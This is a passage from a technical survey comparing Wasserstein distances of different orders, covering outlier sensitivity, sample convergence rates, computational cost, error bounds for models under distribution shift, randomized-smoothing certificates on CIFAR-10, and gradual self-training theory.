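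Assumptions about the clean data limit the ambiguity, but less for larger p. If the average fourth power of the clean data's distance from x is at most 1, a genuine group with 1% of the mass can be at most 3.2 from x. The two possible answers then differ by at most 0.03 for W1 but by up to 0.32 for W2.

The same problem arises in training. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) notes that examples with a high loss may belong to a minority group or may be mislabelled or corrupted. Some methods give these examples more weight, and others ignore them. The paper compares examples by the gradients of their loss, which makes it easier to find the minority group and to detect outliers. The analogous step for Wasserstein distances would be to change the ground distance, which could separate errors from rare cases, as changing p cannot.

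### Using p as a dial

Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, describe p as a setting that tunes sensitivity to outliers, which increases with p. Their method attributes a Wasserstein distance to individual pairs of points. With their recommended setting, each pair's share is proportional to the mass moved between the two points times the p-th power of the distance it moves. In the hospital example, the unusual 1% of images would account for 13% of W1, 69% of W2 and 99.8% of W4. An analyst could then look at those images and decide whether they are errors.

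In *Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions*, Cao and Zhang (2024) look for features whose distributions differ most between classes. They choose W1 partly because it is usually more robust than higher orders. For example, suppose two classes have 1,000 examples each. One feature differs by exactly 1 between the classes for every example, and another is 0 for every example except for a single recording error of 100. The useful feature has W1 = W2 = 1. The useless one has W1 = 0.1 but W2 = 3.16, so W2 would rank it first.

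*Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (2026) describes W1 as less sensitive to outliers than W2, but says W2 has better geometric properties and is more efficient to compute. Someone who chooses W2 for its shortest paths or its Gaussian formula therefore also gets its greater sensitivity to outliers, even if the outliers don't matter for their purpose.

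## How well can each distance be estimated from samples?

A fair coin is a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1. If we toss it n times and a share Z of the tosses are heads, the empirical distribution has mass Z at 1. Turning it into the true distribution means moving a mass of |Z − 1/2| a distance of 1, so

W_p = |Z − 1/2|^(1/p)

The ε^(1/p)·D rule also applies here, with sampling error in place of outliers. The standard error of Z is 0.5/√n, and the table shows how an error of that size affects each distance.

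| Order | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| W2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| W4 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| W10 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| W∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the error takes 4^p times as many tosses, which is 4 times for W1, 16 for W2 and 256 for W4. W∞ is 1 unless exactly half the tosses are heads. The chance of that is about 0.8% for 10,000 tosses and falls as the number of tosses grows, so the W∞ estimate never converges.

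In *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, Fournier and Guillin (2013) point out that the problem with coins also arises for any distribution whose support consists of two parts separated by a gap, however smooth it is within each part. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a random sample will contain slightly too many of one or the other, and the surplus has to cross the gap.

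For finite p above 1, the error is much smaller when there is a real shift. If we compare the fair coin with a sample from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the true W2 is √0.1, or about 0.316, and an error of 0.005 in the share of heads changes it by only 0.008. Peyré proves a general version for distributions on finitely many points: if the dual problem has a unique solution (up to an additive constant), the error in the transport cost is of order n^(−1/2). The true W∞ for the 60% coin is 1, so the estimate of 1 is correct, but we would have got the same estimate from a fair coin.

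### Rates for finite p

For data in k dimensions with enough finite moments, the expected W_p between a sample and its source is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/(2p)) if k < 2p
- n^(−1/(2p)) · (log(1 + n))^(1/p) if k = 2p
- n^(−1/k) if k > 2p.

Fournier and Guillin state this result for W_p^p, so the rates here are the p-th roots of theirs. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit bounds. By the triangle inequality, the error in the distance between two samples is at most the sum of the samples' distances from their source distributions.

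The threshold at k = 2p comes from comparing errors at different scales. Divide the unit cube into cells of side 2^(−j), of which there are 2^(jk). Random errors in the cell counts misplace a total mass of up to about 2^(jk/2)/√n, and correcting them takes moves of length about 2^(−j). The contribution to W_p^p is therefore about

2^(−jp) · 2^(jk/2)/√n = 2^(j(k/2 − p))/√n

If p > k/2, this shrinks as the cells get smaller, so the coarsest cells dominate and W_p^p is of order n^(−1/2), as for the coin. If p < k/2, the finest cells dominate. The refinement stops when there is about one sample point per cell, which happens at a side of about n^(−1/k), so W_p is also of order n^(−1/k).

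The next table shows how many times more data it takes to halve these bounds, ignoring the logarithm.

| Order | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | 10⁹ |
| W2 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 10⁹ |
| W4 | 256 | 256 | 1,024 | 10⁹ |
| W10 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

The order p strongly affects the convergence rate in low dimensions. In 30 dimensions, every order below 15 has the same rate, so the rate gives little reason to choose W1 over W2.

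Heavy tails can slow convergence further. If only moments up to order q are finite, the bound on W_p^p has an extra term n^(−(q−p)/q), which is negligible if q > 2p (for k ≤ 2p) or q > kp/(k − p) (for k > 2p). Fournier and Guillin show that the slowdown is real using a density proportional to |x|^(−q−k) for |x| ≥ 1. With a fixed probability, no sample point lies beyond n^(1/q). A mass of order 1/n lies beyond twice that distance, so it then has to move at least n^(1/q). On a line with q = 3, the heavy tail doesn't affect the n^(−1/2) rate for W1, but it slows W2 from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/6).

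### High-dimensional data

The rate is n^(−1/k) because n points fill a high-dimensional space sparsely. If we divide a k-dimensional unit cube into n equal cells and draw n points uniformly, about 37% of the cells will be empty. The true mass in those cells has to move a distance comparable to their side, n^(−1/k), to reach a sample point.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this rate to derive guarantees for image classifiers on unseen data. Its experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. With n = 50,000 and k = 3,072, n^(−1/k) is 0.996, so the rate is almost the same for 50,000 images as for one. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most K·exp(−K·n·r^k), where r is the allowed distance and K is a constant. With r = 1/2, r^k is 2^(−3072), and the bound is useless unless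 K is extremely large. The paper leaves an empirical check of these guarantees to future work.

Choosing the points more carefully doesn't help, because the lower bound that Weed and Bach (2017) prove in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* holds for every distribution on at most n points, including one chosen with full knowledge of the source. Peyré proves that for W1 in k ≥ 3 dimensions, no estimator of the source distribution improves on the rate n^(−1/k) uniformly over all densities between 1/2 and 3/2 on the unit cube.

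Smoother densities allow a faster rate. If the density has one square-integrable derivative, blurring the sample before computing W1 improves the rate from n^(−1/k) to n^(−2/(k+2)). In ten dimensions, the rate improves from n^(−1/10) to n^(−1/6). However, the blurred distributions are continuous, and approximating them accurately takes many more points than the original sample contains.

Low intrinsic dimension is a more promising reason to expect faster convergence on real data. Weed and Bach show that if the number of balls of diameter r needed to cover nearly all the mass grows like r^(−s) as r shrinks, and s > 2p, then W_p converges at about n^(−1/s), regardless of the number of coordinates. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a smooth five-dimensional surface, n^(−1/s) would be 0.11 instead of 0.996.

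Real data would lie only approximately on such a surface, but the faster rate can still hold for practical sample sizes. In a space of diameter 1, if all the data lie within 0.01 of a suitable five-dimensional set, Weed and Bach's bound has the n^(−1/5) rate up to about 41 million points. At smaller sample sizes, clustered data behave like a distribution with finitely many values. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, the n^(−1/(2p)) rate holds up to 25,000 points for W1 and 62.5 million for W2. These results assume a bounded space, and *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) extends them to unbounded ones.

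### When the W∞ estimate converges

For the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, W∞ between a sample and the true distribution equals the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. This gap averages about 0.87/√n, or 0.009 for 10,000 points, whereas W∞ was 1 for the coin.

The interval differs in having no gap. Jylhä and Rajala's bound, described earlier, limits W∞ in terms of W_p whenever the support is compact and connected. Sample points always lie in the support, so under these conditions W∞ converges because W_p does.

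García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, show how fast. They assume a bounded, connected region with a reasonably regular boundary, and a density that lies between two positive constants. With high probability, W∞ is then at most a constant times

- (ln n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2) in two dimensions
- (ln n / n)^(1/k) in k ≥ 3 dimensions.

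They also show that these rates are the best possible. In k ≥ 3 dimensions, the rate for W∞ is therefore only a logarithmic factor worse than the n^(−1/k) rate for W1. Since W_p ≤ W∞, the same bound applies to every finite p. In three dimensions, the general bound for W10 has a rate of n^(−1/20), but for these distributions the rate is close to n^(−1/3). Raghvendra and colleagues say that the empirical W∞ does not converge in two dimensions, which is true of some distributions but not of these.

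The lower limit on the density matters because the region connecting two clusters can hold very little mass. Suppose two equal clusters on a line are joined by a bridge of length L that holds a thousandth of the mass. With 10,000 points, the typical surplus in one cluster is 0.005, which is more than the bridge holds, so some mass has to travel the full length L. Mass can move shorter distances along the bridge only when the surplus falls below 0.001, at around 250,000 points. Even with 25 million points, W∞ is about L/10.

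Whether the distribution is bounded also matters. W∞ between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is infinite, because the Gaussian has mass arbitrarily far from every sample point.

### Bias when there is no shift

The usual estimate of W_p, the plug-in estimate, is the distance between the two empirical distributions. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never coincide, so the estimate is positive even when the true distance is zero.

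In high dimensions this bias can be larger than any shift of interest. If two samples of 10,000 points are drawn from the same standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions, a typical point in one sample is more than 8 away from its nearest neighbour in the other. No coupling can move a point less than the distance to its nearest neighbour, so the plug-in W1 is above 8 even though the true distance is zero. Moving the whole distribution by 8 would give a true W1 of that size.

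A permutation baseline shows how large the estimate would be without a shift. We pool the two samples, shuffle them, divide them into two groups of the original sizes and compute W_p, then repeat this a few hundred times. If the original distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, that is good evidence of a shift. This can work even when the bias is large, because W_p varies little around its expected value from sample to sample, as Weed and Bach prove.

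For two samples of coin tosses, W2 is the square root of W1 in every shuffle, so W1 and W2 give the same test. W∞ is 1 in the original data and in nearly every shuffle, so a test based on it can't detect a shift.

In high dimensions, subtracting the baseline from the distance between the source and target samples underestimates a shift of the mean. The random displacement between matched points is nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the squares of the two add. For example, if two halves of the source sample are 8 apart, and equally large samples from source and target are 10 apart, the shift is closer to √(10² − 8²) = 6 than to 10 − 8 = 2.

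Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, subtract squares in this way. They split the source sample into halves S′ and S″ and the target sample into halves T′ and T″, and estimate the distance as

| ½W(S′, T′)² + ½W(S″, T″)² − ½W(S′, S″)² − ½W(T′, T″)² |^(1/2)

The first two terms contain both the shift and the sampling bias, and the last two contain only the bias. For W1 on data with Gaussian-like tails, Chen and Xia prove that the probability of an error above any fixed size falls exponentially as the sample sizes grow. The theorem applies only above an unspecified sample size, which could grow very quickly with the dimension.

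In their simulations the estimator remained accurate for normal distributions in 70 dimensions, where the plug-in estimate was far too high. That test shifted the mean, which suits the formula well, but the estimator does worse when the spread changes. Suppose the target is the source multiplied by σ, and let c be the average inner product between matched points in two samples from the source. If we use W2 in the formula, the four terms combine to (σ − 1)²·c on average, but the true squared distance is (σ − 1)²·70. Matched points are more than 8 apart, so c is below 38 and the estimator underestimates the distance by at least a quarter. W1 should behave similarly, because distances between matched points are nearly equal in high dimensions.

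### Computational cost

On a line, sorting the samples once is enough to compute the distance for every p. In higher dimensions, an exact algorithm for matching n points takes on the order of n³ steps in the worst case. Changing p changes only the terms d(x, x′)^p, but large values of p cause rounding problems. With p = 10, moves of 0.01 and 1 give terms that differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so standard double-precision arithmetic loses the smaller term when adding them.

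Sinkhorn's algorithm is faster but approximate. It minimises

∫ d(x, x′)^p dπ + β · KL(π ‖ μ⊗ν)

where μ⊗ν is the coupling that pairs source and target points independently. The penalty spreads the mass of the coupling more evenly. The algorithm starts from a matrix with entries exp(−d(x, x′)^p/β) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until both marginals are right. Each pass takes about n² steps, and storing the full matrix for 10,000 points takes 100 million entries. Peyré describes a way to replace the matrix with a product of two thin ones, so that the cost of a pass grows only linearly with n. The construction works for straight-line distance with p up to 2 and fails in general above that, which is a practical advantage of W1 and W2.

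The penalty also makes estimation easier. For squared straight-line distance and Gaussian-like tails, Peyré gives an n^(−1/2) rate in every dimension when β is fixed, for a version that subtracts each distribution's transport cost to itself. However, a fixed β leaves a bias relative to the exact transport cost. Shrinking β reduces this bias but increases the sampling error, and the best balance under Peyré's bounds gives a rate of only n^(−1/32) in ten dimensions. Those bounds are conservative, but they give no evidence that Sinkhorn avoids the dimension problem for the exact distance.

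Sliced distances avoid this problem because they measure a different quantity, the average distance between one-dimensional projections of the data. For data within distance R of the origin, Peyré proves that the expected error of sliced W1 is at most R(1/√n + 1/√m) for samples of n and m points, in any dimension. Using L random directions adds at most R/√L. With 10,000 points in each sample, using 2,500 directions makes the two bounds equal. Computing the distance along each direction only requires sorting the projected points.

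However, slicing also shrinks the distance being estimated. Moving a distribution by 1 in 70 dimensions shifts its projection by only about 0.1 in an average direction, so sliced W1 is about 0.1. The n^(−1/2) rate is specific to order 1. A two-point distribution still has two points after projection in almost every direction, so sliced W2 converges at the same n^(−1/4) rate as in the coin example.

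For two samples of 10,000 points, the binary search described earlier finds W∞ in about 27 matching tests, each taking on the order of n^2.5 steps with a standard matching algorithm, so computing W∞ exactly is no harder than computing W2 exactly. Approximating W∞ with a large finite p is less practical. For 10,000 points, the bounds W_p ≤ W∞ ≤ n^(1/p)·W_p guarantee an answer within 10% only when p is at least 97, and at p = 97 a move half as long as the longest one contributes about 10^(−29) as much to the total.

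## How does p change a bound on a fixed model's error?

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much worse a network could perform on its own images than on the source images if it isn't retrained. The hospital knows how well the network performs on the source images and has a bound on W_p between the two sets of images. The answer and the best choice of p both depend on how the loss changes as the data move.

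### Lipschitz losses

Write z for a labelled example (x, y) and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it. If ℓ has Lipschitz constant L, then ℓ/L has constant 1, and by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem its average changes by at most W1. Multiplying by L gives

|∫ ℓ dν − ∫ ℓ dμ| ≤ L·W1(μ, ν)

Because W1 ≤ W_p, the average loss changes by at most L·W_p for every p, but a larger p can only loosen the bound. If we know only L and W1, no bound is better than L·W1, because some function with Lipschitz constant L always reaches it.

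*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) bounds the change in average loss for an R-Lipschitz classifier and a loss that is ρ-Lipschitz in both the output and the label. The change is at most ρ√(R² + 1)·W_p for every p ≥ 1. The square root appears because inputs and labels can both move. The constant doesn't depend on p, so p = 1 again gives the tightest bound.

Some papers use W2 even for Lipschitz losses. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) limits shifts by a cost comparable to squared distance, so its bound must be in terms of that cost. The proof first derives a bound of L times the average distance, then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the average with the root mean square. The bound before that step is the W1 bound, which is tighter.

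Many common losses are Lipschitz. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists the logistic loss, the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) and the newsvendor loss, which is the cost of ordering too much or too little stock.

### Finding the Lipschitz constant

For a neural network, L is usually harder to obtain than W1. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) considers a model trained to predict the values of an unknown function. If the function and the model have Lipschitz constants K and K′, the absolute error has a Lipschitz constant of at most K + K′, so moving to new inputs adds at most (K + K′)·W1 to the average error. The paper notes that computing these constants is NP-hard and infeasible in practice.

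An upper bound on L is enough for a guarantee. The simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but this grows very quickly with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 3,300, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the guarantee is uninformative unless W1 is below 0.0003. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses tighter methods that track how far each layer's output can vary. It also assumes that the distribution of labels at each input stays the same. Without that assumption, the bound needs an extra term that cannot be determined from unlabelled target data.

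*TRACE* (2026) replaces L with an estimate. It measures the gradient of the loss with respect to the input on held-out examples, and takes a high percentile of the gradient's length, such as the 99th. This gives a more realistic number but no guarantee. Suppose the gradient has length 1 on most examples and 100 on half a percent of them, so the 99th percentile is 1. If only the examples in that half a percent move, each by 0.1 in the steepest direction, W1 and the estimated bound are both 0.0005, but the average loss can rise by 0.05.

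### Bounds for a small group

Setting p = 1 gives the best bound on the average loss over all the data, but a higher p can give a better bound for a single group. Suppose the group makes up a share s of both the source and the target, and mass cannot move between groups. W_p^p then splits into a weighted average over groups, as it did over classes, so the distance within the group is at most W_p/s^(1/p). *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits group fairness under Wasserstein shifts, splits the distance by group and label in this way.

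For a group with 1% of the data, the factor 1/s^(1/p) is 100 for W1, 10 for W2 and 1 for W∞. If every patient's data move by 0.5, all three distances are 0.5 for the whole population. The resulting bound on the group's own shift is 50 from W1, 5 from W2 and 0.5 from W∞. Measuring W1 within the group would be better still, but requires knowing who belongs to it and having enough samples.

### Squared loss

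Let e(z) = f(x) − y be the error of a regression model f, and suppose e has Lipschitz constant L. Its square need not be Lipschitz, because the slope of e² grows with e. We can factor the change in the loss instead:

|e(z′)² − e(z)²| = |e(z′) − e(z)| · |e(z′) + e(z)|

Now average over a W2-optimal coupling. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of the first factor is at most L·W2. That of the second is at most A + B, where A and B are the model's root mean square errors on the source and the target. So

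|B² − A²| ≤ L·W2·(A + B)

and dividing by A + B gives |B − A| ≤ L·W2. The target's mean squared error is therefore at most (A + L·W2)². If A = 1, L = 1 and W2 = 0.5, it can rise from 1 to at most 2.25.

On an unbounded space, no function of W1 can bound the mean squared error, because W1 places no limit on W2. For example, if the error equals the position, then A = 0 and L = 1. Starting from the earlier source of 1,000 points at 0, W1 is 0.1 whether one point moves 100 or every point moves 0.1, but the mean squared error becomes 10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The W2 bound gives exactly these values.

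If errors never exceed M, the squared error has Lipschitz constant at most 2ML, so W1 gives a bound of 2ML·W1. With M = 100, the bound is 20 for both shifts, which is twice the true increase for the outlier but 2,000 times the true increase for the uniform move.

The same reasoning shows that for a loss of |e|^q with q ≥ 1, the q-th root of the average loss changes by at most L·W_q. W_p gives no such bound on an unbounded space when p < q, and gives a looser one when p > q.

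Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, use W2 alongside a relative squared loss. Their network simulates an oil field one time step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next step. The inputs therefore drift away from the simulator states used in training. If each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies existing differences by at most L, then after n steps W2 between the predicted and true states is at most

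δ(L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

They estimate L ≈ 1.15 and δ ≈ 0.003 for gas saturation, the share of the rock's pore space that gas fills. Over the 30 steps in their data, the bound grows from 0.003 to about 1.3. If δ limits the error at every state, a recursion of this kind holds for every p, so the reason to choose W2 is the squared loss.

### The share of wrong predictions

The error rate is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz when the data can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If every source point is 0.001 from the boundary on the correct side and moves 0.002 straight across it, W_p is at most 0.002 for every p, but the error rate rises from 0 to 100%.

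A bound needs some space between the data and the boundary. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the boundary. Suppose every correctly classified source point has a margin of at least γ, and labels cannot change as mass moves. A target point can then be a new error only if its mass moved at least γ. Markov's inequality limits how much mass can do so under a W_p-optimal coupling π:

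π(d ≥ γ) = π(d^p ≥ γ^p) ≤ ∫ d^p dπ / γ^p = (W_p/γ)^p

The error rate therefore rises by at most (W_p/γ)^p. If W∞ is below γ, some coupling moves all mass a distance less than γ, so the error rate doesn't rise. The table compares two shifts for γ = 1.

| Bound on added error | Every point moves 0.5 | One point in 1,000 moves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From W1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| From W2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| From W4 | 0.0625 | 100,000 |
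| From W∞ | 0 | none |
| True share that moves at least γ | 0 | 0.001 |

A move of length d contributes (d/γ)^p to the bound, where γ is the margin. Raising p therefore shrinks the contribution of moves shorter than the margin and increases that of longer ones. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the W2 and W4 bounds for the outlier are useless.

When most of the mass moves a little and a small fraction moves far, an intermediate p can give the smallest bound. For example, if 99.9% of the mass moves 0.5 and the rest moves 10, the bound is 0.51 for p = 1, 0.35 for p = 2 and 1.12 for p = 3. The bound is valid for each p, so we can compute several and keep the smallest, but even 0.35 is far above the true value of 0.001.

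The bound can't be improved without further information when W_p is at most γ. If a share (W_p/γ)^p of the mass lies exactly γ from the boundary and moves straight to it, the distance is W_p and the model can misclassify all of that mass.

Real datasets usually contain some points very close to the boundary. We can then choose any γ and count all correctly classified points with a smaller margin as possible errors:

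added error ≤ (share of source points with margin below γ) + (W_p/γ)^p

Suppose the share of points with margin below γ is γ, and every point moves a distance of 0.01. Choosing the best γ for each p gives error bounds of 20% from W1, 8.8% from W2 and 1% from W∞. If instead one point in 1,000 moves a distance of 10 and the rest stay put, W1 is still 0.01 and still gives a bound of 20%, but the W2 bound rises to 88% and W∞ gives no useful bound.

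For p = 1, the margin bound is also a Lipschitz bound for a loss that is 1 for wrong predictions and, for right ones, falls linearly from 1 at the decision boundary to 0 at distance γ. This loss has Lipschitz constant 1/γ and is never smaller than the error. However, replacing the zero-one loss with a smoother one can change which of two models looks better. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) rank models by their worst expected loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the source. They prove that this ranking agrees with ranking by robust accuracy only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss, plus an offset that may depend on the label.

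### A guarantee for any classifier

Margins are as hard to compute for a deep network as Lipschitz constants. Kumar and colleagues avoid both by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. Let S(x) be the distribution of noisy versions of x, and let h(x, y) be 1 if the original network classifies x correctly and 0 otherwise. The randomized classifier's accuracy on the example (x, y) is the average of h over the noise:

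h̄(x, y) = E[ h(x′, y) ], with x′ drawn from S(x)

Any score between 0 and 1 can take the place of h, so the method also covers measures of overlap such as Dice.

Nearby inputs x have similar noisy versions S(x), as measured by total variation (TV). Suppose TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(d(x₁, x₂)) for some increasing, concave function ψ. Then, by the theorem, the randomized classifier's accuracy differs between source and target by at most ψ(W1).

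The proof uses a W1-optimal coupling under Kumar and colleagues' infinite label cost, so matched examples have the same label. The average of a function with values between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation, so h̄ differs by at most ψ(d) within each pair. Averaging over the pairs and applying Jensen's inequality gives

∫ ψ(d) dπ ≤ ψ( ∫ d dπ ) = ψ(W1)

Jensen's inequality holds in this direction only because ψ is concave. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) mistakenly call ψ convex once in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, the published version of the work. Without noise, a classifier with margin γ could be unaffected by moves shorter than γ and fail completely on longer ones. This step function is not concave, and the smallest concave function above it is min(d/γ, 1), which gives the margin bound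 W1/γ again.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction,

ψ(d) = erf( d/(2√2σ) ) = 2Φ( d/(2σ) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and erf is the error function. The formula is exact, because two equal Gaussians a distance d apart differ only along the line between their centres. A W1 of 0.1σ can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, a W1 of σ by 38 and a W1 of 2σ by 68. The slope of ψ is steepest at zero, where it is about 0.4/σ, so h̄ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ whatever the network. More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly with distance, but it usually lowers accuracy on the source too.

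Jensen's inequality discards information about individual moves. With σ = 1, moving one point in 1,000 by 100 gives ψ(W1) = 0.04, although the accuracy can fall by at most 0.001. Here a higher p doesn't help even when every point moves equally far. To gain from W2 as the margin bound does, total variation would have to shrink like d² for small d, which is impossible for additive noise. If it did, we could split a move into n equal steps, each with a total variation of order 1/n². By the triangle inequality, the total variation for the whole move would be at most of order 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows. Moving the input would then leave the distribution of its noisy versions unchanged.

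### The results on CIFAR-10

To compute the guarantee, we draw labelled source examples, classify one noisy version of each, take a lower confidence limit on the accuracy, and subtract ψ(ε) for a chosen distance ε. The result holds for every target distribution within W1 distance ε of the source, so we don't need target data or have to compute a Wasserstein distance, but we still have to justify the choice of ε. The calculation took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence.

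CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so 100,000 samples must reuse some of them. The confidence level therefore strictly applies only to those images, not to the wider distribution they came from. Extending the result to that distribution adds an uncertainty of about one percentage point for an accuracy near 87% on 10,000 test images.

Adding noise to the pixels works poorly for natural shifts. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves the image by 0.05 × √3072, about 2.8. With σ = 0.5, ψ(2.8) is above 0.99, so the guarantee allows accuracy to fall by more than 99 points. Kumar and colleagues therefore add noise to the parameters of a transformation instead. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the power of three parameters and then rescales the image. Applying two colour shifts in a row is the same as adding their parameters, so the total variation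 between noisy images is at most that between the noisy parameters. With σ = 10, a value they use in one comparison, doubling the red channel of every image lowers accuracy by at most 4 points.

Noise this strong often makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than the others. The most extreme version keeps one randomly chosen channel, rescales it and sets the other two to zero. Colour shifts then have no effect on the noisy images, so ψ is zero and the certified accuracy is 87.1% at any finite Wasserstein distance. Rotating the hue by a random angle similarly gives a certified accuracy of 87.9% under hue shifts. These two results don't depend on p, because the randomized classifier performs identically before and after the shift. The ground distance is infinite for every other kind of change, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a slight blur.

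For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform on a square of side a, and ψ(d) = min(d/a, 1). With a = 12, a shift with a W1 of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. In all three comparisons, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of the same kind. The published version reports similar trends on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

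### Average and per-image limits

An adversarial attack, which alters images slightly to cause errors, is also a distribution shift. If the average change is ε, the attacked images are within W1 distance ε of the originals. Kumar and colleagues test an attacker who exploits the averaging by changing only the images on which the network is easily fooled. Their certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack. If an attacker instead has a fixed limit on the change to each image, W∞ stays within that limit, but this doesn't improve the certificate, which depends only on W1.

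The theorem also applies to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers alter each image so that models trained on the altered images fail on clean ones. The altered images are the source and the clean ones are the target. If the alterations are small, a randomized classifier that does well on altered validation images must do nearly as well on clean ones. In the experiments it did, but achieving this greatly lowered overall accuracy.

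Later work uses the same ideas. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) represents each example by a distribution, such as a Gaussian around it, and limits attacks by the total variation between the original and perturbed distributions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the more common form of smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent class. The smoothed prediction cannot change within a certain radius of the input. That radius is about 1.16 if the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies receive the same class.

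Such a radius is a lower bound on the margin, so higher orders can tighten the error bound again. Suppose the majority vote classifies 80% of the source images correctly with a radius of at least 1. If every image then moves by 0.5, the error rate on the target is at most 70% by W1, 45% by W2 and 20% by W∞. However, the majority vote needs many noisy copies of the image for each prediction, while the randomized classifier needs one.

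## Why did gradual domain adaptation theory move from W∞ to W_p?

The bounds for a fixed model are useless when the target is far from the source. But if the data drift slowly, we can sometimes retrain the model along the way without new labels. Gradual domain adaptation does this with unlabelled data from a sequence of intermediate distributions.

The first error bound for gradual domain adaptation, from 2020, requires every step of the sequence to be small in W∞. A 2022 bound uses W_p instead, because a few outliers can make W∞ very large. The error in the 2022 bound also grows only linearly with the number of steps, whereas in the 2020 bound it can grow exponentially. This slower growth comes from other parts of the proof, not from the change of distance.

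### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a method called gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on labelled source data.
2. Use it to label the data from the next distribution. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier on the pseudo-labels, with regularization that favours a wide margin.
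4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each distribution in turn, ending with the target.

One of their examples has only two data points. The positive point starts at (1, 1) and the negative one at (−1, −1), and the source classifier uses only the sign of the second coordinate. The positive point then moves to (1, 1/3) and on to (1, −1/3), while the negative point mirrors it. By the end, the source classifier gets both points wrong, so self-training directly on the target trains a new classifier on the wrong labels.

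The intermediate points solve this. After the first move, the source classifier still labels both points correctly. A new classifier that separates them by a wide margin has to rely mostly on the first coordinate, so it also labels both correctly after the second move.

### The W∞ bound

The 2020 theory covers linear classifiers with score w·x + b, where the length of w is at most R and the sign of the score is the predicted label. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and, for a right label, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the size of the score rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 0. A point with a score of size 1 is at least 1/R from the boundary, so minimizing this loss favors a margin of 1/R. The theory assumes that the class proportions stay constant and that, within each class, the W∞ distance between consecutive distributions is at most some ρ below 1/R.

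If the source loss is zero, every source point is at least 1/R from the boundary. Each point moves less than that, so all the pseudo-labels are correct. If some classifier separates the new distribution with the same margin and we have unlimited data, the new classifier also has zero loss. We can repeat this for any number of steps, however far the target is from the source. The argument depends on W∞ because a little mass could cross the boundary at every step even if W1 or W2 were small.

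If the source loss isn't zero, the proof bounds the resulting error in two parts. First, a point can get a wrong pseudo-label only if the old classifier already misclassified it or gave it a score of at most ρR. Such a point had a ramp loss of at least 1 − ρR, so the share e of wrong pseudo-labels is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR.

Second, let α* be the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the new distribution. That classifier's loss on the pseudo-labels is at most α* + e, and the newly trained classifier does at least as well on them. Going back to the true labels adds at most e again. Together,

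new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · (old loss) + α* + (sampling error)

where the sampling error is of order 1/√n for n unlabelled examples. If the source loss α₀ is at least α* at every step, then after T steps the loss is at most

(2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) · (α₀ + sampling error)

The ramp loss matters here because it never exceeds 1, even for a wrong pseudo-label. The hinge loss is more common but has no upper limit, and Kumar, Ma and Liang give an example in which two steps of self-training with it lead to 100% error even with unlimited data.

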